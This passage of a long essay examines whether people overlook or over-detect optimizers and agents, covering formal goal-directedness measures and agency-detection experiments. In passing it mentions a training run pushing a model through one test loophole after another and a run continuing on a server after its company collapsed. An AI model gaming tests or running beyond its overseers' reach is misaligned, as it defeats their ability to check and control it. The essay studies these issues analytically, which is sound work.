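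If the activity of each of the worm's genes could only rise, fall or stay the same, there would be 3 to the power of 39,721 combinations, a number with almost 19,000 digits and far too many for the cells to have tried one after another. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may instead treat barium as a case of a familiar problem, such as overexcited nerves, and reuse a solution that evolved for that.

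The size of the space rules out blind trial and error, but it doesn't rule out a simple mechanism. A thermostat controls a boiler without searching through all the boiler's possible states. Likewise, if one old stress response corrects any disturbance of the voltage across a cell's membrane, the worm needs no further search. Kapsetaki and her co-authors also analysed only worms that had fully recovered, so their 132 genes show the state the successful worms reached but not how they reached it.

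Even on this modest reading, the worm's tissue is an optimizer, since it restores a working head after a disturbance. Fields and Levin report that tadpoles whose faces experimenters have scrambled also recover, turning into largely normal frogs as their eyes and jaws take new paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back. But *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* describes facial defects that tadpoles of the same species do not correct. Someone who saw only those tadpoles would have little reason to suspect that their faces had a target shape.

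These examples are about what worms and tadpoles can do and don't measure how often people overlook it. For the claim about people, Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, points to the senses, which face outward and suit medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds. He suggests that people with a kind of inward-facing tongue that tasted their blood would naturally see how cleverly their liver and kidneys keep them alive.

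The thought experiment is about sensitivity (d′), since the inward tongue would give people evidence to distinguish a working kidney from an idle one. Engineers already have something like this tongue for training runs, because a chart of the score directly shows progress toward the target. If they still overlook the optimizer, the lack of a sense organ doesn't explain why.

### Morgan's Canon and the cost of guessing low

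Scientists might also miss optimizers because they have adopted a rule that favors low estimates of mental ability. Near the end of the nineteenth century, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out the rule that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Suppose a dog lifts a latch with its nose and gets out of the garden. If the dog could have learned to do this by trial and error, a researcher who follows *Morgan's Canon* will not credit it with understanding latches. *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* describes the rule as a reaction to Charles Darwin and George Romanes, who held that human and animal minds differ only in degree and who often used anecdotes.

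Fields and Levin reject the Canon, which they call a kind of scientific mind blindness, because it settles in advance which way to err. They want observers instead to propose various goals and spaces for the same system and judge each proposal by how well it lets people predict and control the system's behavior.

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) describes the drawbacks of attributing too much or too little agency to a system. Attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat doesn't help anyone control the temperature. But someone who sees only wires and metal will try to warm the room by rebuilding the circuit instead of turning the dial, which changes the target temperature without requiring her to know how the thermostat reaches it. Training a dog requires even less knowledge of its inner workings, because rewards and punishments are enough.

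Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, conclude that overestimating agency is no worse than underestimating it. Under the decision rule from error management theory, an observer for whom the two errors are equally bad should say "agent" whenever an agent is more likely than not. A follower of Morgan behaves as if false alarms were worse. If they were three times as bad, she would need a probability of 75% before saying "agent". If they all agreed that a system was 60% likely to be an agent, Bongard and Levin would call it one and the follower of Morgan would not.

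They treat the errors as equal because both make people deal with the system less effectively. That shows that both errors do harm, but not that they do equal harm, and Johnson and colleagues argued that two opposite errors almost never do. The balance seems more likely to vary from case to case. An engineer who suspects a plot behind an ordinary software fault wastes an afternoon. If she instead mistakes the effects of a training run for a string of unrelated faults, she may patch one loophole in the test after another while the training run keeps pushing the model into the next.

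Morgan's Canon also hinders people from noticing optimizers less than its critics imply, because it restricts claims about minds. Saying that a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees doesn't attribute any mental faculty to it, high or low, so someone who follows the Canon strictly could still recognise every optimizer. The Canon would cause misses only among people who assume that anything that pursues a target must have a mind.

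### The case for over-detection

Bracanović believes that writers on AI ethics treat too many developments as pressing moral problems. He compares them to several ethicists who condemned a couple for conceiving a child whose bone marrow might save their dying daughter. The ethicist James Rachels, in the 1991 essay from which Bracanović takes his title, thought that they had judged in haste, and conceiving a child for this purpose has since become largely uncontroversial. Bracanović blames three evolved tendencies: people see agents too readily, turn merely emotional situations into moral ones, and pass on alarming news faster than reassuring news.

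Bracanović probably puts the most weight on the first of these. He relies on the theory of the hyperactive agency detector, which he takes to be oversensitive to signs such as bilateral symmetry and seemingly goal-directed motion. Robots show many of these signs. Programs that are only text on a screen can have a similar effect, and he recalls that users of ELIZA, a primitive 1966 chatbot, came to believe it was intelligent and sympathetic. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had achieved a form of understanding or awareness. Yet Bracanović holds that current AI systems "are not agents in any meaningful sense of the word", because they have no intentions, emotions or desires.

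If engineers can make this mistake, he sees little reason to think that ethicists are immune. They read about AI all day, and many of them work with chatbots. Their training makes them receptive to strange ideas, and their field already has the concept of an "artificial moral agent". Expertise also doesn't seem to protect much against bias. In an experiment he describes, philosophers with doctorates in ethics changed their verdicts on familiar moral puzzles depending on the order in which they read them, just as other people did. An ethicist on a large technical project also has a professional reason to find problems, because without them there would soon be no work for an ethicist to do.

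Bracanović acknowledges that no study has examined whether AI ethicists over-detect agency, and he calls his evidence circumstantial. He points out that they often write about what AI systems believe, intend or understand, but people use such words as shorthand for all sorts of things. He also cites a March 2026 database search that found 938 works on the ethics of self-driving cars since 2010, about 59 a year, compared with roughly 25 a year on the ethics of cloning since 1997. He warns against reading too much into such comparisons. They bear more on his thesis about excessive worry than on agency detection, because a person can worry about a car's brakes without thinking the car has a mind.

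His premise that current systems are not agents depends on what "agent" means. He says that, for simplicity, he groups together everything from the pursuit of goals to sentience and moral status. Many computer scientists require much less of an agent. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told Scientific American that his field has for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise does not require an agent to have humanlike mental states. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy after learning that its decisions affect the world differently. A delivery program that replans its routes when a bridge closes has at least some agency of this kind, whether or not it desires anything.

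Under the thin notion of agency, an ethicist who calls such a program an agent is correct. She would be wrong only if she also said that it suffers or deserves rights. To show that ethicists over-detect agency, a researcher would have to choose one definition of agency, find systems that meet it and systems that don't, and count how often ethicists call each kind an agent.

### Whether both can be right

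Crook thinks that fears of underestimating and of overestimating AI systems are compatible, because neither of the familiar concepts, "tool" and "agent", gives people good intuitions about current AI, so they err in different directions in different contexts. The two writers' examples fit this view, since Bracanović writes mainly about robots and chatbots, which move or talk, and Crook writes about a recommender, which does neither.

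A single habit could cause both under-detection and over-detection. Suppose a person calls something an agent whenever it has a face, a voice or a moving body. In a forest where 90% of agents and only 10% of other things have such a cue, her rule gives her an excellent d′ of about 2.6. She then moves to an office where 30% of the optimizers have a face or a voice, and so do 30% of the programs that optimize for nothing. With the same rule, she now misses 70% of the optimizers and raises false alarms at 30% of the other programs. Her d′ falls to zero because the cues are equally common in both groups, so she would need different evidence to tell them apart.

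This reconciliation works as long as the two philosophers are talking about different systems. But Bracanović says that current AI systems in general are not agents, and that includes recommenders. He might accept that a recommender reliably pushes people toward longer sessions and still refuse to call it an agent, in which case he and Crook disagree mostly about the word "agent". Or he might see the argument about recommenders as an example of the habit he describes, in which a philosopher sees a hint of agency in software and finds a moral problem there. Crook could reply that someone who sees no agency in a recommender is missing an agent that has no body. Neither account of the other's mistake is much use until someone establishes whether the recommender steers toward a target, and formal tests of optimization can address that without relying on intuitions about agents.

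## How to tell whether an optimizer is there to be missed

To count the optimizers that people miss, a researcher needs a list of which systems optimize for something and which don't. She can't make it by asking people which systems look purposeful, because their impressions are what she wants to check. Several tests proposed since 2020 are based instead on how a system responds to interference or how well a goal predicts its behavior. These tests give different results for some systems, including thermostats, so the number of misses in a study depends partly on the test.

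### Disturb it and wait

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, and still does so after a disturbance. To apply the definition, a researcher starts the system in many states and checks whether it ends up in the same few. Then she disturbs it partway through and checks again.

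Many things that merely settle down or stay put fail this test. Billiard balls come to rest, but if someone nudges one while it is rolling, they come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't bring back a drop that is already outside. A team building a house passes, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back.

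A very small training run passes too. Suppose a program adjusts a single number, w, to make the penalty (w − 3)² as small as possible. The penalty is lowest when w is 3. At each step the program calculates the slope of the penalty, which is 2(w − 3), multiplies it by a step size of 0.1, and subtracts the result from w:

new w = w − 0.1 × 2(w − 3)

Each step therefore leaves 80% of the previous distance between w and 3.

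| Moment | w | Distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 | 10 |
| After 10 steps | 4.07 | 1.07 |
| Someone adds 5 to w | 9.07 | 6.07 |
| After 10 more steps | 3.65 | 0.65 |

Without the interference, the distance after 20 steps would have been about 0.12. The program needs about eight more steps to get that close, so the interference delays it but doesn't change the point it approaches. Nothing here has a body or moves through space. Flint gives a similar example, a program that calculates the square root of two. He can overwrite its current estimate while it runs and still get the right answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong one.

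The program recovers from changes to w but not from every change to its code. If someone raised the step size to 1.1, w would jump back and forth across 3, and its distance from 3 would grow by 20% at every step.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl also meets Flint's definition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the bowl and rolls back if someone pushes it up the side. If the bowl had the right shape and were filled with syrup, the ball's distance from the bottom would shrink by a fixed proportion every second, much as w approaches 3. This is a serious objection, because if balls in bowls are optimizers, people constantly overlook optimizers and nothing interesting follows from that.

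Flint accepts that the ball is a weak optimizing system and describes several ways stronger ones differ from it. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome, and how large they can be. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would send the system to a different target. *Duality* is whether one part of the system optimizes another. The table applies these measures to the ball, the program and a robot whose goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley.

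| | Ball | Program | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers from a push | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gets past a barrier | No | No | Yes, if it is capable enough |
| Takes a new target after a tiny change | No | Yes, if someone replaces the 3 with a 7 | Yes, if someone edits its memory |
| Has a separate part that does the pushing | No | Yes, the code that changes w | Yes, the robot itself |

Robustness separates the robot from the ball but does little to separate the program from the ball. If the penalty had a shallow dip somewhere between 13 and 3, w could settle there, just as a ball would settle in a dent in the bowl. Duality does separate the program from the ball, but it would also exclude trees. A tree cut down at the base can grow a new trunk, and Flint argues that no single part of the tree does the optimizing.

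Retargetability is the most useful measure here. Anyone who knows about gravity knows where a falling ball is going. But two training runs can use almost identical code and push toward very different targets, so someone who knows the code can still fail to notice what a run is pushing toward.

The two systems also differ internally. Before changing w, the program calculates how a small change would affect the penalty, while the ball calculates nothing. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* includes the ability to represent how actions lead to outcomes among its conditions for agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues more generally that a test of agency has to consider the mechanism that produces a system's behaviour, because outward behaviour can mislead.

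A researcher can therefore exclude balls by requiring that a system be retargetable as well as able to recover. She should choose her criteria before collecting any answers, since she could otherwise raise or lower the miss rate by changing them.

### Change what its actions do

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* builds on a definition from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), under which an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe. The rock blocks the water as well as a plug would, but it isn't aiming to, and it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, however, would probably change its prices.

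Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. One time in four, it slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it heads left, 30%. A simplified version of the test goes like this:

1. Move the cheese, so that it is on the left nine times in ten, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this.
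2. Check whether the mouse now heads left, which has become the 70% option.
3. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant, for example by always carrying it to the same square, and check that moving the cheese no longer affects which way it heads.

The last step shows that the mouse was responding to what its choice would cause. A similar experiment shows what the mouse wants. If its position stops affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

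A thermostat on its own passes Flint's test for an optimizer but fails this test for an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues do count a thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently.

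The ball is a harder case than the rock because it comes to rest in a different place if someone reshapes the bowl. A researcher who treated its resting place as its action and its height as the effect might therefore classify it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues prove their procedure correct only under certain assumptions, including that only an agent's decisions respond in this way. They also acknowledge that its results depend on which variables the researcher includes.

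Even so, the test can reveal targets that specialists have overlooked. Some researchers worry that a recommender trained to get clicks will push users toward extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Tom Everitt and others had suggested training it on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and concluded that it would then have no incentive to change those opinions. But engineers commonly build such models from past clicks, so if people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and then the recommendations would too. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, which Everitt co-wrote, such a recommender is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The original diagram was ambiguous about where the model came from, so the earlier conclusion may have been right for the system Everitt and his colleagues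 had in mind.

### How much a goal helps to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better the best goal-based prediction is than a random guess.

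Imagine a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes to it 80% of the time. The calculation takes five steps:

1. Propose a goal, such as a value of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.
2. Predict what mice of every level of competence would do, by making the probability of each action proportional to e^(β × the action's expected value). At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and at higher values it more reliably chooses the better action.
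3. Pick the β that best fits the real mouse. Here it predicts an 80% chance of going to the cheese.
4. Average the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the same average for a coin toss, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The result is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because both patterns are equally unlikely to be accidents. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

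Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of an optimizer. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for programs that moved in the best possible way around a simulated grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. The score, summed over many moves, was 37.8 with one goal square but only 18.9 with four, which made the task easier. Likewise, if people would keep watching almost any list of videos, a list that keeps them watching is weak evidence of a program that optimizes for watch time.

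MEG is better at confirming an optimizer than at ruling one out. If a recommender pushes toward longer sessions and a researcher checks only whether it pushes toward a political party, she may get a score near zero. A low score therefore can't establish that a system isn't an optimizer, and she needs systems that aren't optimizers to count false alarms. The safest way to get them is to build them, for example by writing a program that shuffles videos at random. MEG also requires trying different behaviours in the system's environment, which a company can do with its recommender but an ordinary viewer can't.

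A low score may also mean that a system can't reach its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 measure by Everitt and others that accounts for this by assessing a language model's goal-directedness relative to its abilities. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to reach a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. They could also recover a rough map of its position and the goal's from the model's internal activity.

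Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes measuring how far a system is from an ideal agent. The ideal agent combines curiosity, which leads it to situations that it predicts badly, with *empowerment*, which means having many options with predictable results. The researcher first works out what reward the system behaves as if it were maximising, and does the same for the ideal agent. She then removes differences that don't affect which behaviour is best, puts both rewards on the same scale, and measures the distance between them:

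M = distance(standardised reward of the system, standardised reward of the ideal agent)

A distance of zero means the two match. Kapelko concedes that the definition of the ideal has rather weak formal grounds, and supports it mainly by matching familiar goals such as self-preservation to curiosity and empowerment. The distance seems unsuitable as an answer key for optimizers, because the program that adjusts w has neither curiosity nor empowerment and so would probably be far from the ideal, even though it reliably returns to its target.

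Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single scale is arbitrary because there are so many possible goals and environments to weight. To count misses, it is safer to ask whether a system pushes toward one named target under stated conditions.

### The training run, the model and the company

When a viewer complains that an app is trying to keep her watching, she could mean the training run, the finished program or the company. Each can pass or fail a test for being an optimizer independently of the others.

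| System | Possible target | After a disturbance | When its actions have different effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Settings that score well | Usually recovers | Produces different settings |
| Finished face recogniser | None | Has no target to return to | Does not adapt |
| Finished recommender with fixed settings | Longer sessions | May draw a viewer back | Usually does not adapt until retraining |
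| Company | Revenue | Staff repair the damage | Staff change the plan |

Flint's example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system is a face recogniser, which takes in a photograph, produces an answer and stops. But the training run that produced it was an optimizer. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the process of training a program by reward as an agent, but usually not the trained program, because its settings no longer change. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

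Newer models make this division less clear. In one of Arghal and colleagues' grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of attempts. Its settings were the same in both cases, so the finished model passed something close to the test in *Discovering Agents*. It didn't pass perfectly, because when two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time.

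A company can optimize for watch time using software that doesn't itself optimize for it. For example, its staff might test several fixed rules for ordering videos and keep whichever one increases viewing. Software could also keep optimizing without the company, for instance if a training run continued on a rented server after the company that started it had gone bankrupt.

An analyst can also miss an optimizer by looking at only one part of a program. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in which one part rates actions and another chooses the highest-rated one. The part that rates actions is trained only to predict rewards accurately. An analyst who treated it as the only agent would conclude that nothing in the system was trying to increase the reward, although the two parts together are.

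A viewer who says that the company is after something but the software isn't may be right. A study that asked her only about "the app" could wrongly record that she missed an optimizer. The opposite mistake is also possible. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that companies have an incentive to convince the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from the company to the model. Someone who accepts that account may detect an agent in the software and overlook the company behind it.

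### If agency lies in the description

On Dennett's view, attributing a goal to something describes it in a way that may or may not be useful. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse in a maze is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger, and doubt that its behaviour could settle the matter in general. In a maze with no cheese, MEG is zero whether the mouse is searching for some or wandering at random. They conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

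They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to work out from a network's settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. But Arghal and colleagues found traces of a goal in a model's activity while it was working, so this result doesn't show that goals leave no internal trace.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we choose to draw its boundary, which variables we consider, and what we count as pursuing a goal and as adapting. One could even say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat has the goal of always giving the same output. Abel and colleagues also point out that any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero, so behaviour alone cannot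 establish what a system is maximising.

However, something can depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact within it. A train's speed depends on the reference point, but a passenger passing a platform at 100 kilometres an hour is wrong if she thinks she is stationary relative to it. Similarly, once a researcher has specified the program, the number w and the disturbance, it is a fact that w returns to 3. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies similarly to the interpretive view, arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit by specifying the goals it covers.

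The interpretive view also allows for misses, because a person can fail to use a description that would have helped her predict what happens. Suppose two people learn that someone has just raised w to 9.07, and each guesses what it will be ten steps later. One thinks w is an ordinary stored number and guesses 9.07. The other knows the program pushes w toward 3 and guesses 3. The true value is 3.65, so the first person is off by 5.42 and the second by 0.65. The first person has missed the optimizer, whether or not the program "really" has a goal.

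An engineer who worked through the arithmetic would predict 3.65 exactly without thinking of a target. On the interpretive view she has missed nothing, since a description in terms of goals would not improve her prediction. But she couldn't work through the arithmetic for a training run with billions of settings, where the best available prediction may be that the score will recover. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Researchers can therefore test whether people miss an optimizer by asking them to predict what a system will do after a disturbance, without asking whether it is an agent.

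## Laboratory and virtual-reality tests of the false-alarm bias

When psychologists test how well people detect walking figures or voices, they choose which displays and recordings contain a figure or voice, so they can count hits and false alarms and calculate response bias (c) directly. They designed most of these experiments to test theories of religion, but the results also matter for whether people miss abstract optimizers. The claim that people lose their extra readiness to infer an agent when there are no animate cues can be true only if they have this readiness when the cues are present, and most of the experiments did not find it.

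### Fear and false alarms

If natural selection made people quick to detect agents because agents were dangerous, frightened people should be even quicker. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tested this in six experiments at the University of Amsterdam with 233 people, most of them students, reported in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*.

Four of the experiments used a *point-light walker*, a human figure reduced to 12 white dots that mark the joints. In half the displays, the dots moved together as a walking person. In the other half, each dot moved in the same way but from a random position, so that no figure appeared. The experimenters hid both kinds among 48, 96 or 192 distracting dots and asked whether a person was there. Of the other two experiments, one used moving shapes and the other used a voice speaking number words under white noise.

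| People analysed | Frightening condition | Comparison | Task | Overall lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Pictures of snakes, guns and knives | Pictures of fireworks and skydiving | Walker | "No" |
| 32 | The same pictures | Pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches | Walker | "No" |
| 31 | Unsettling classical music | Calm classical music | Walker | "No" |
| 58 | The same unsettling music | The same calm music, for a separate group | Walker | "No" |
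| 37 | The same unsettling music | The same calm music | Moving shapes | Slightly "yes" |
| 31 | A dark virtual basement | A virtual desert | Voice | "No" |

Fear did not significantly change c in any of the six experiments. Some of the attempts to frighten people were weak, and in the second experiment participants found the toilets and cockroaches as unsettling as the guns. The basement worked better, with anxiety averaging 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.80 in the desert, but people were no more inclined to report a voice there.

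Participants' overall response bias is a bigger problem for HADD than the missing effect of fear. In all five experiments with a human figure or voice, c was above zero, so participants leaned toward saying that nobody was there. Across the six experiments, people still reported an agent or an intention in 26.1% of the trials without one, but an observer who leans slightly toward saying that nobody is there can produce that many false alarms. With a d′ of 1 and a c of 0.14, she would raise false alarms at 26% of the empty displays and miss 36% of the walkers.

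Only the test with moving shapes showed a bias toward answering "yes". Participants watched short clips of geometrical figures and judged whether the figures were moving intentionally. They saw intention in 96% of the clips in which the figures did things like chase each other, in 10% of those in which the figures bounced off each other and the walls, and in 55% of those in which they moved at random. Maij and colleagues think that people may be readier to see intentions than to see bodies, though they warn that the bias was small. The random clips may also have been misleading, because their designers kept the figures from touching, and a figure that never touches its neighbours can look as though it is avoiding them. Even so, the shapes had no faces or limbs, so the result counts against the view that the bias needs a body.

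### A snake pit and a quarry

Andersen (2017), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, explains false alarms without any special detector for agents. He applies *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensations and revises the guesses that fit badly. A guess wins if it explains the evidence well and was probable to begin with:

P(agent | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | agent) × P(agent)

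The left side is the probability of an agent given the evidence, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability of the evidence if an agent is there. The second, the *prior*, is the probability of an agent before the evidence. Dividing the result for "agent" by the result for "no agent" gives the rule that the woman in the tall grass used to update her odds.

Andersen imagines a person in the dark whose shoe bumps into something. In a snake pit she will probably experience it as a snake, and in a stone quarry as a stone. If the bump feels equally typical of both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her confidence that she has kicked a snake should equal the proportion of snakes among the things on the ground. She should be 90% sure in a pit where nine in ten of those things are snakes, and 1% sure after the same bump in a quarry where one in a hundred is.

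On this account, most false alarms require both an expectation of agents and poor evidence. HADD predicts that fog will make people see more animals that aren't there. Andersen predicts this mainly where people expect animals. He also predicts the same error for lifeless things, which would not happen if the error came from a detector that evolved for agents. For example, he thinks people asked to look for tumbleweed in a virtual world that had none would report more of it in bad visibility than in good.

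His best illustration is a helmet producing weak magnetic fields, which the neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed could make 80% of people sense a presence. Swedish researchers borrowed the equipment from Persinger's laboratory and found that wearers had unusual experiences just as often when it was switched off, although Persinger disputed that they had used it properly. Suggestible people reported more of these experiences. A Danish team that included Andersen then cut people off from most sights and sounds, gave them a helmet that did nothing, and told them it would make them sense a presence, and some of them did sense one.

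### Two virtual forests

Andersen and three colleagues tested the model directly in a preregistered study, *Agency detection in predictive minds* (2019). Participants looked for beings in a virtual forest that contained none. Those who expected a high probability of meeting one made far more false detections than those who expected a low probability. Unreliable sensory conditions also increased false detections, but much less.

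Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, tested fear again. The frightening pictures and music in Amsterdam had no connection to the walkers, so they made the agents themselves frightening. They analysed results from 199 Czech and Slovak adults, who each spent five minutes in a dark, foggy virtual forest, again empty, and pressed a button whenever they sensed one of the beings said to live there. A recording told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, but led both groups to expect the same number of beings.

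People who expected hostile beings pressed the button 4.89 times on average, and the others 3.08 times. A few people pressed very often, one of them 61 times, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060, with a cutoff of 0.05). A further test could not rule out an effect large enough to matter, so the result does not show that danger makes no difference. More anxious participants pressed more often, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and does not show whether anxiety caused the detections or resulted from them.

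Most of the false detections started with a sound. Participants based 161 on something they had heard and 57 on something they had seen, and they reported seeing a being in only three cases. Some mistook their own virtual footsteps for someone else's. One person who had heard the warning about hostile beings imagined something like Slenderman, a faceless monster from internet horror stories, while people in the neutral group imagined forest fairies and shy, harmless creatures.

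About 65% of the participants pressed the button at least once. A researcher had just told them that the forest had beings in it, so this is not evidence of a natural bias toward agents. The forest was empty, so there were no hits or misses from which to calculate d′ or c. Someone who pressed ten times might be very ready to say yes, or might be bad at telling a footstep from a creaking branch.

### Walkers in the noise

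*I see moving people*, the 2026 experiment by Szymanek and colleagues, allows both calculations because half of its displays contained a walker. The 74 participants, aged 18 to 40, each judged 160 displays much like those used in Amsterdam. In each display, a walker or a scrambled walker appeared for two seconds among 24, 48, 96 or 192 distracting dots. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told one that 75% of the displays would contain a walker and the other that 25% would. The true share was 50% for both groups. To support the false percentages, the practice displays included more walkers for the group told 75%.

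The group that was told 75% said yes more readily at every noise level. The table shows how d′ and c changed as the noise increased. Values of c are relative to the 75% group's value at the lowest noise level, so a higher number means more reluctance to say yes.

| Distracting dots | Change in d′ | c, told 75% | c, told 25% | Gap in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 48 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
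| 96 | −1.57 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 192 | −2.10 | 0.54 | 1.07 | 0.53 |

The gap between the groups roughly doubled from the lowest noise to the highest. A widening gap is what Andersen's model predicts, and signal detection theory shows why. If an observer believes that 75% of the displays contain a walker, and both errors are equally bad, the odds start at 3 to 1. She should say yes unless the evidence is more than three times as typical of a scrambled display, which puts her threshold at a likelihood ratio of 1/3. When the two bell curves have equal spread, the best c is the natural logarithm of that threshold divided by d′:

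c = ln(1/3) ÷ d′ = −1.1 ÷ d′

An observer who believes the probability is 25% has a threshold of 3, so her best c is +1.1 ÷ d′. The two observers' best values of c should therefore differ by 1.1 when d′ is 2 and by 2.2 when d′ is 1. The real participants differed by much less, but their expectations did matter more as the evidence got worse.

These results count against HADD, which predicts that ambiguous evidence will make people more willing to report an agent. Both groups became more reluctant. Judging by the average changes in d′ and c, false alarms became somewhat more common with more noise, but misses increased far more.

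Szymanek and colleagues count the experiment in favour of Andersen's model. The gap between the groups does support it, but the growing reluctance to say yes as the figures got harder to see does not. An ideal observer who expects walkers in 75% of the displays should say yes more readily as the figures get harder to see, because she has less reason to abandon her expectation. The group told 75% became more reluctant instead, and its c rose by 0.54.

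Perhaps people kept looking for a figure as clear as those they had practised on, which had only 12 or 24 distracting dots around them. If participants had kept the same cutoff while the figures became fainter, c would have risen by 1.05, half the fall in d′. It rose by 0.54 in one group and 0.80 in the other, so on this explanation people relaxed their standard, but not enough to keep c from rising.

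It is also unclear whether expectation changed what people saw or only what they answered. At the highest noise level, someone told the share was 75% could have pressed "yes" most of the time without seeing anything. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adding a group that knows the true share is 50%. Expectation had no detectable effect on the 26 people who guessed the study's purpose before it was half over. That makes it less likely that the others were trying to please the researchers, but it suggests that a stated percentage affects only people who believe it. This analysis was exploratory, and Szymanek and colleagues did not preregister any part of the study.

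Some of the false alarms may have been responses to a real animate cue, because each dot in a scrambled display still moves like part of a person.

### Believers and sceptics

If false alarms encourage belief in spirits, we might expect believers to raise more of them. The early evidence Andersen reviews is mixed. In one experiment by Michiel van Elk, believers in the paranormal reported more walkers than sceptics did at low and medium noise, but not at high noise, where HADD should be most active. In a study by Tapani Riekki and colleagues, believers saw more faces in pictures of objects and scenery that had none. But in another of van Elk's experiments, believers were better than sceptics at telling faces from houses. In a later series of five experiments, three found an effect of religiosity and two did not.

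More recent studies have mostly found no link between supernatural belief and false detections. *VR study shows how easy it is to get people to incorrectly think …* (Dolan, 2020) describes an experiment in which people with stronger belief in supernatural agents did not make more false detections, although people with certain superstitions may have. Maij and colleagues found no link in a combined analysis of 130 people, though those who saw the world as a dangerous place said yes slightly more readily. In the foggy forest, the number of button presses was unrelated to religion, spirituality or belief in supernatural agents. Among the 74 people who looked for walkers, supernatural belief alone explained less than 1% of the variation in c. In a more complicated analysis, belief seemed to matter in combination with noise and expectation, but the effect vanished when the researchers examined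 the two noisiest levels separately.

These studies could have missed a real link between belief and false alarms, because the Amsterdam and Czech samples contained few religious people. Belief might also cause false alarms. Andersen argues that ghost stories can lead to ghost sightings as well as result from them, because people learn from religious teaching where to expect spirits, and praying with closed eyes or holding rituals at night removes evidence that might correct those expectations.

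### Optimizers that nobody expects

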